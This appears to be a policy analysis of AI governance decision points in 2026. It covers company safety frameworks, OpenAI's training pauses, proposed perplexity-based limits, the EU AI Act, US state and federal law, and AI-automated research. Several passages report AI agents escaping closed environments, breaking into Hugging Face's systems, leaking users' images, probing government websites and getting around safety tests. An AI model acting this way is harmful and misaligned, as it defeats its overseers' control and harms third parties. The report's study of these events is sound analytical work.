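Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It detailed the safeguards for the nearer levels but left the later ones largely undefined.

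On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to grade itself publicly against a list of nonbinding safety goals.

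Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. For example, the research organisation RAND had found that no one could currently protect a model's weights against the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is the problem of the ten firms again, in which a firm that holds back alone loses and changes little.

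Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people make binding commitments because they expect to want something different later, and competition was a foreseeable reason to want to continue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

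Anthropic could restore the promise at any time, but people would be harder to convince. Removing it was pivotal only if the company would otherwise have kept it. A developer that controls its own policy can rewrite it on the day its model reaches the threshold. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 20 months after it first took effect, then issued four new versions between February 24 and May 26, 2026.

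Developers can also set very different thresholds for the same ability. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic uses a later baseline, so it isn't directly comparable, but its range is wide enough that people could easily disagree about whether a threshold of two had been met.

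### What a developer can take back

| Who has the model | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | All access, within minutes or hours | Anything the model did while it was running |
| Selected partners | Partners' access | What the partners learned or built |
| The public, through the developer's servers | Access, or only the newest version | Harm already done, and disruption for people who relied on the model |
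| Anyone who downloads the weights | Only its own download page | Every copy, and every modified version that others make |

Internal use is the easiest kind of release to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company stopped its staff from using a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

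Withdrawing a model is more expensive once it has paying customers. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion a week by turning off everything it sells, not counting its customers' losses. If only the newest model proves dangerous, gradual progress makes withdrawing it cheaper, because the company can move customers back to the previous model, which is nearly as good. This works less well if the company discovers the problem several versions later, when customers have built products that the older model can't run.

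Once a developer publishes a model's weights, recalling them is equally hard whether the model is slightly or much better than its predecessor. The developer can't see how people use their copies or fix faults in them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. There are still good reasons to publish. Independent researchers can study the model, small companies can adapt it cheaply, and people who depend on it don't have to fear that the developer will cut them off.

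Publishing a model that is barely better than those already public may have little effect by itself, but the effects can add up if developers compare each new model only with the last. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 10 percent of the time with the best public model, and a developer will publish any model that raises this rate by less than 5 percentage points. If each new model adds 4 points, the developer publishes them all, and after eight releases the success rate is 42 percent. A fixed limit of 25 percent would have stopped the fourth release. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing every model with the tools people had in 2021.

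Users can stop using weights that the developer can't recall, though they may find it difficult. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, and companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

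The warning is plausible for a company that has customised a model and built its products around it, but less so for one that could switch models with a few software changes. The cost of removal also depends on whether an equally cheap replacement exists, which is presumably one reason the chairs want American ones. If removal takes three years, a government that expects to need these models out of its power grid by 2030 has to order their removal by the start of 2027. Companies' individually small decisions to adopt a model could therefore together leave the government with a deadline. Even a complete American ban would not remove copies in other countries.

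### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company could have kept the model for its own staff, but chose to give selected organisations access so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

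The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

In the meantime, the selected organisations could look for flaws and repair them before the public had a model of that class, and those repairs would last whatever Anthropic did next. Starting with a restricted release also kept more options open, because Anthropic could widen access later. If it had released the model to everyone and then withdrawn it, attackers would have kept whatever they had found. If competitors had stayed on the earlier trend, they would have needed about seven months to catch up, so Anthropic could perhaps have waited longer. But it couldn't know in advance whether they would stay on that trend, and waiting meant giving up sales.

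The choice of when to open access mattered more for hospitals and banks with unpatched software than for the long-term future of AI. It would have mattered much more if a single successful attack could have done permanent damage.

### OpenAI's August and September pauses

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a closed environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on August 7, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to both.

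For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned run for longer and ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards. Work that didn't yet meet its new security standards also remained paused. Staff began to monitor many more training runs, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

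OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it took a narrower step than a complete halt. It had only preliminary evidence that Astra was at that level, and one could regard the new security rules as the promised safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also dismantled the team that judged whether a model had reached a threshold. The threshold did affect OpenAI's behaviour, but its executives decided how much, and by October the public was using GPT-6 Astra.

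Anthropic had a similar choice and carried on, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

The new security rules didn't prevent another escape. On September 20, OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with outside tools, after a model broke out of its closed environment and reached the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge, adds that OpenAI had disclosed other incidents, in which agents leaked users' images and probed government websites. Stopping the agents could not make the leaked images private again.

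During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now conducts its most advanced training without a live internet connection and can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

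OpenAI's leadership chose both pauses, and could instead have continued, stopped only the affected systems, or stopped for longer. Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. At recent rates, that much time adds about one point on Epoch's index, or makes the time horizon 17 percent longer. OpenAI would have lost that much if the pauses had stopped all progress on its models, but it probably lost less because some work continued. OpenAI said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it remained among the leaders.

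The safeguards that came out of the pauses will probably matter more than the delay. Neither pause meets the strict definition of a decision point, since OpenAI could have reversed each within days and there is little sign that the long-term outcome depended on either. The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop and restart its most important work. A pause would be more pivotal if the model could escape permanently or would soon do most AI research.

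### The proposal for shared limits

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

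On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring AI progress by how well a model predicts text. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

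A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when models score between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to keep getting worse. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

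Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

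Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions, use the same computing power for reinforcement learning, and sell a much more capable system.

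Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its score per token look better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 70, where lower is better. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their scores per token are 0.70 and 0.54. A limit at 0.60 would stop the second company but not the first. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

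Zach Stein-Perlman objected in the comments that companies would keep discovering better methods while obeying the limit. If a rival stole those methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could rise very quickly. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power companies use or require a delay before they deploy new models. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A combination of measures would be harder to game than any single one, and Pachocki proposed using others alongside perplexity.

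### Decision points or small permissions

The spacing of the limits affects how much depends on each decision. If developers used Epoch's index and its recent trend continued, limits ten points apart would come up every eight or nine months. Limits two points apart would come up about every seven weeks, too soon for a long laboratory trial. If each of ten small steps carried an independent 1 percent chance of a permanent loss of control, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. A reviewer might reasonably approve every step when looking at one at a time, but would have to justify the whole 9.6 percent to approve all ten together.

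Wide spacing helps only if the reviewer can refuse permission to proceed. A company that holds itself back may lose customers to its rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. A shared limit would reduce that risk because every company would have to stop, provided that each could check on the others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk staff have. If other developers did the same, they could at least find out when one of them had crossed a limit, but they would still need a penalty for crossing it, which probably requires a law.

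A developer that trains a model past a capability limit can still keep the weights secure, test the model and delete it, but it can't take back weights once it has published them or somebody has stolen them. A limit on publication or security could therefore create a more decisive choice than a limit on training, even if both were set at the same score.

The effect of the first limit may depend largely on how developers word the milestone for passing it. If they require only "sufficient" safeguards, each company can decide that its own are sufficient, and the limit will probably be loosened in small steps. A specific requirement, such as a monitor that catches 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts in a test run by outsiders, would set a standard that a company could fail to meet. The people who write that requirement could have more influence than those who later apply it, much as the customs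 official who suggested Article 177 did in Europe.

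## Regulatory choices that may set a lasting path

A company can rewrite its own safety framework quickly, but changing a law takes months or years and needs the agreement of many people. Lawmakers may therefore be making more lasting choices about AI than companies are. Some researchers go further and say that AI is creating a critical juncture. For this to fit the definition given earlier, policymakers would need more freedom now than they had before or will have afterwards, and their choices would have to last much longer than the period in which they made them.

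### Claims that AI has reached a juncture

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) starts from an example in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while western lords didn't and feudalism weakened. In this account, a critical juncture is a large shock that turns a small difference between institutions into a big one.

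Nagar and Eaves expect AI to have a similar effect. It affects many industries in different ways and changes faster than laws do. Access is also very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Governments also see AI differently. The United Arab Emirates sees it as a way to industrialise, Britain set up an institute to test it for dangers, and others worry mainly about jobs.

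These are good reasons to expect countries to respond differently, but they don't show that governments have an unusually wide range of choices now. In the plague example, the outcome depended largely on how powerful the lords already were, so it resembles what Riedl and Roberts call an activating juncture, in which earlier conditions matter more than choices. Nagar and Eaves also expect much less divergence if AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, because governments would have time to copy what worked elsewhere. They judged the pace by METR's older doubling time of seven months. The current doubling time of 3.6 months strengthens their case for divergence.

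Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, considers it fairly settled for now that international institutions are weak and that companies and experts dominate. Whether monitoring and enforcement will work is still open, and depends partly on standards bodies and auditors. A catastrophe or a widely publicised incident could also change the direction of policy. The auditing of AI companies could therefore reach a decision point even if international law does not.

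*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the American midterm elections of November 2026 "may prove a turning point" for the industry. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. The drop suggests that investors expect policy to change, but Congress hasn't changed it yet.

### The EU AI Act

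The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or manufacturers build into medical devices. Its chapter on general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Generative AI became popular in late 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, and surprised most policymakers.

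This part of the Act best fits the idea of a critical juncture, because new technology had loosened the constraints on the negotiators and they had limited time to agree. They also came close to choosing self-regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to codes of conduct, and negotiators settled on binding rules only in December, after three days of talks.

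Lawmakers revised other parts of the Act before those parts took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the amendments from a larger package and passed them quickly so that they would apply before the high-risk duties did. The amendments took effect six days before those duties were due to apply.

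| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI-made child abuse material and sexual deepfakes | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
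| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the requested standards only in October 2026.

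Schiff expected major updates to become harder once the Act was law. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so at least this update was fairly easy. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gained time. If so, the real decision about high-risk systems will come in 2027, when companies can ask for another postponement.

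The rules for general-purpose models look more durable. They survived the revision, and the Omnibus widened the powers of the AI Office, which supervises them. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on August 2. The Commission can now fine a model's developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current rate of revenue. Companies that have hired staff and changed their procedures to comply will have less reason to fight the rules, and some may want to keep them so that competitors bear the same costs. But companies will have little reason to make these changes if the Commission never uses its powers.

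### California's two bills

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law on much the same subject.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, with a public copy | Required | Required |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
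| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

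The veto closely fits the description of a near miss. The legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom alone had a few weeks to decide whether it became law. He objected that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive role could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53.

For now, California has lost the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published plan, but the developer decides what the plan says and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

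The veto is legally easy to reverse because the legislature can pass a stricter bill in any session, but doing so may be politically harder now that lawmakers can point to SB 53 as a law already in force. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which makes SB 53's approach look more like a model for other states. The veto would have a much more lasting effect if Congress took away the states' power to pass stricter laws.

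### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, but its defeat was not inevitable. Two days earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a leading Republican critic of the ban, had agreed to a five-year version, then withdrew her support. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. If the compromise had held, California might have been unable to enforce that law, or might have lost federal money for doing so.

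Despite the defeat, Republicans were promoting similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main pre-emption attempts up to late November 2026, none of which was a statute. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes pre-emption, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

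The campaign may have had an effect anyway. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on giving people notice. At the time, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the 2024 law, and no court had ruled. The lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is short for a law, but at the current pace METR's time horizon would double ten times in that period. If AI takes over AI research during those three years, states would regain their powers only after the years when they most needed them.

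The bill they later introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, all of which California's two bills dealt with. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, under which stricter state laws would survive. If the federal law required incident reports within 30 days, for example, a floor would let a state require them within 15, which a ceiling would prevent.

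The choice between a floor and a ceiling is the best candidate for a decision point among the American cases. A few members of Congress will write the clause, probably in the next session, and states could keep experimenting under a floor but not under a ceiling. Removing a ceiling would take another act of Congress, which a minority of senators or the president could block. Article 177 had a similar effect in Europe because it determined who could bring later questions to which court. Even under a floor, someone would have to decide which of two different laws is "more protective", so judges could end up settling much of the matter.

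### The international initiatives of autumn 2026

On September 21, 2026, a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement calling for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original list of signatories didn't include the United States or China.

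On September 23, the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology, and Amodei warned that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The statement refers to AI systems that had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. Constraints on policymakers had clearly loosened, since companies that might have been expected to resist rules were asking for them.

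The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. His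 office published the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

None of these initiatives has committed a government to anything hard to undo. A country that signed the leaders' call could ignore it and lose only some credibility. Brakel (2026) welcomed the call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, a statement for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, but asked for binding oversight. He also warned governments against giving the companies a liability shield in return. Such a shield could outlast the rest of a deal because companies would defend it.

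Earlier international efforts also lost momentum. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI risks, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. Schiff compares AI governance to climate policy, in which countries share broad goals but choose their own targets and face little enforcement.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that progress on binding international rules for AI has stalled and will probably restart only after a major disruption. It compares the effects of earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all major economies at once, people understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. It led to new banking rules and the Financial Stability Board, which still helps coordinate financial oversight. COVID-19 killed more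 than seven million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements, because governments blamed one another and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 is a closer comparison to this year's AI incidents. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any new international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction. The escapes of OpenAI's models did less visible damage and came from one company. If Chatham House is right about what makes a crisis productive, the escapes are more likely to lead to new practices inside companies and some national laws than to a treaty. But three crises chosen for their differences can't establish which condition matters most.

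It is too early to call autumn 2026 a near miss. It will have been one if governments negotiate seriously during Guterres's year and narrowly fail. If they never start negotiating, the statements will be evidence only that leaders were worried.

### Gradual change in the rules

Some of the rules for AI have changed through drift, without any comparable decision, much as a minimum wage loses value when legislators leave it unchanged. When deepfakes first appeared, American social media platforms removed the ones that people reported as copyright infringements but left up those reported as privacy violations, according to a 2024 study that Nagar and Eaves describe. Copyright law gave the platforms a reason to act, though nobody had designed it to protect people from fake images of themselves, and there was no similar law on privacy.

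New laws can also become outdated as AI advances. The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. If METR's current trend continues, AI time horizons will grow about 22-fold in that time. The Commission can update some of the Act's lists and guidelines, but systems that take over whole jobs may not fit categories lawmakers wrote for tools that sort job applications.

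Voluntary practices can also become legal requirements, or something close to them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, other developers followed, and SB 53 now requires large developers to have one. Schiff describes the companies' long safety reports as "emerging quasi-standards". In Europe, the Commission points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models and hasn't asked for formal standards. Following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance with the Act that following a formal standard would.

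This process can preserve weak standards as well as good ones. Schiff compares it to organic food certification, where producers can sometimes choose their auditors and lobby to make a label easier to earn. If AI companies choose their own auditors and help write the tests, a poor test could become normal practice before any legislature has debated it.

Agencies have also tried to use existing powers in new ways. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement suggested that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. A court could reject the FTC's theory, but until one does, a state legislator has to consider the cost of defending a new AI law against it.

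In regulation, gradual change and brief chances to act depend on each other. A practice had spread over two years before the signing of SB 53 made it compulsory. Europe's voluntary code has so much influence because negotiators put binding rules for models into the AI Act in 2023.

Lawmakers have mostly revised duties that hadn't yet taken effect, as in Colorado and with Europe's rules for high-risk AI. Before a rule takes effect, companies can see what it will cost them, while few people have benefited from it or built their work around it. The months before enforcement may therefore matter more than the day a leader signs the law. Executive orders are even less durable, since a new president can revoke them at once, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI safety.

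### Judging a juncture while it is under way

Whether a period is a critical juncture depends partly on what happens afterwards, so nobody can yet know that AI governance is in one. Capoccia and Kelemen's formula scores a juncture partly by the natural logarithm of the ratio between how long its results last and how long the juncture itself lasted. If the autumn of 2026 was a three-month juncture and its results last one year, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.4. If the results last 20 years, the ratio is 80 and the logarithm is 4.4. With the same change in probabilities, the second score would be about three times the first, although everyone had made the same choices in 2026.

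A gradual takeoff makes this problem worse because the stakes may rise every year. Suppose governments' choices could change the chance of a good outcome by 5 percentage points in 2024, 10 in 2026 and 20 in 2028. Someone in 2026 would see that governments' influence had doubled and might declare a critical juncture, but the most important choices would still be two years away. People in 2028 would have equally good reason to declare one, because that influence would have doubled again.

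People who say that now is the moment to act often benefit from saying it, because it helps campaigners raise money and politicians win support. They could still be right, but a better test is whether a specific decision would be hard to reverse. A federal ceiling on state laws would be hard to reverse if Congress enacted it, but the autumn's international statements are not yet hard to reverse.

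### Inaction as a choice

Leaving the law alone can have effects as lasting as changing it. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, which the US government funded and partly designed. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024. Kim argues that when the public doesn't choose a direction, "the momentum of whoever is already moving" determines it. Nagar and Eaves similarly argue that a government that doesn't adapt its laws accepts whatever the old ones produce.

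Kim's example of an alternative is genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, rather than trying to compete with biotechnology companies. The comparison supports Kim's view that governments can set terms for a technology they don't own. It is less encouraging about the prospects for one global standard, because Europe and the United States chose very different terms.

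Failing to regulate AI counts as a choice when identifiable people know of a realistic option and don't take it. A parliament that has never considered a rule hasn't rejected it in any useful sense. Congressional leaders have had proposals for national AI rules in front of them throughout 2026, so further delay would be their choice.

Britain's government has also chosen to wait. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Waiting could produce better law, since companies would face similar rules in several countries. If the talks failed, Parliament could still pass a bill in 2028. But if the AI Futures Project is right that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, companies would have started using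 them before that bill could regulate how they did so.

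## Handing AI research and authority to AI systems

A company whose AI systems outperform its own researchers would have to decide how much to let them do without human involvement. In a Guardian interview of December 2, 2025 (available as Magzter's *Ultimate risk AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control*), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that people must choose by 2030 whether to let AI systems increase their own abilities by running their own training, a step he described as the "ultimate risk". Kaplan thought this could set off a beneficial "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI increasingly quickly, or be the moment when people lose control. He wanted governments and the public to take part in what he called "the biggest decision".

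A decision point requires identifiable people to make the choice, and humanity as a whole has no procedure for making it. Anthropic has been more specific about who might decide. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company asks in a research agenda how to run a "fire drill" that would test how laboratory leaders, boards and governments make decisions in an intelligence explosion.

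In September 2026, several prominent people called for restraint. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and until researchers have made it safe. Brakel endorsed Türk's call and asked countries to invest in technology for verifying how others use AI hardware, which an agreement between the United States and China would need.

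Some AI companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does this work fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that self-improvement in the broader sense has been going on for years, because programmers use one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A ban on the broader kind would take programming assistants away from AI companies, while a ban on full autonomy alone would let a company automate almost everything as long as a person approved the result.

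### How much research companies delegate

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents finish a task without anyone stepping in.

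| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

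OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 40 to 70 percent of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 47 to 63 percent, even if the agents had not improved.

The 46 percent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. Anthropic publishes a figure closer to such a share for its own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

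Even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of work done by AI could be misleading. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that such figures don't account for how AI changes the work a company does. For example, a team might keep running 10 experiments by hand and have agents run 90 more that it would otherwise have skipped. AI would then run 90 percent of the team's experiments, but the team would not have handed over any of the work it used to do.

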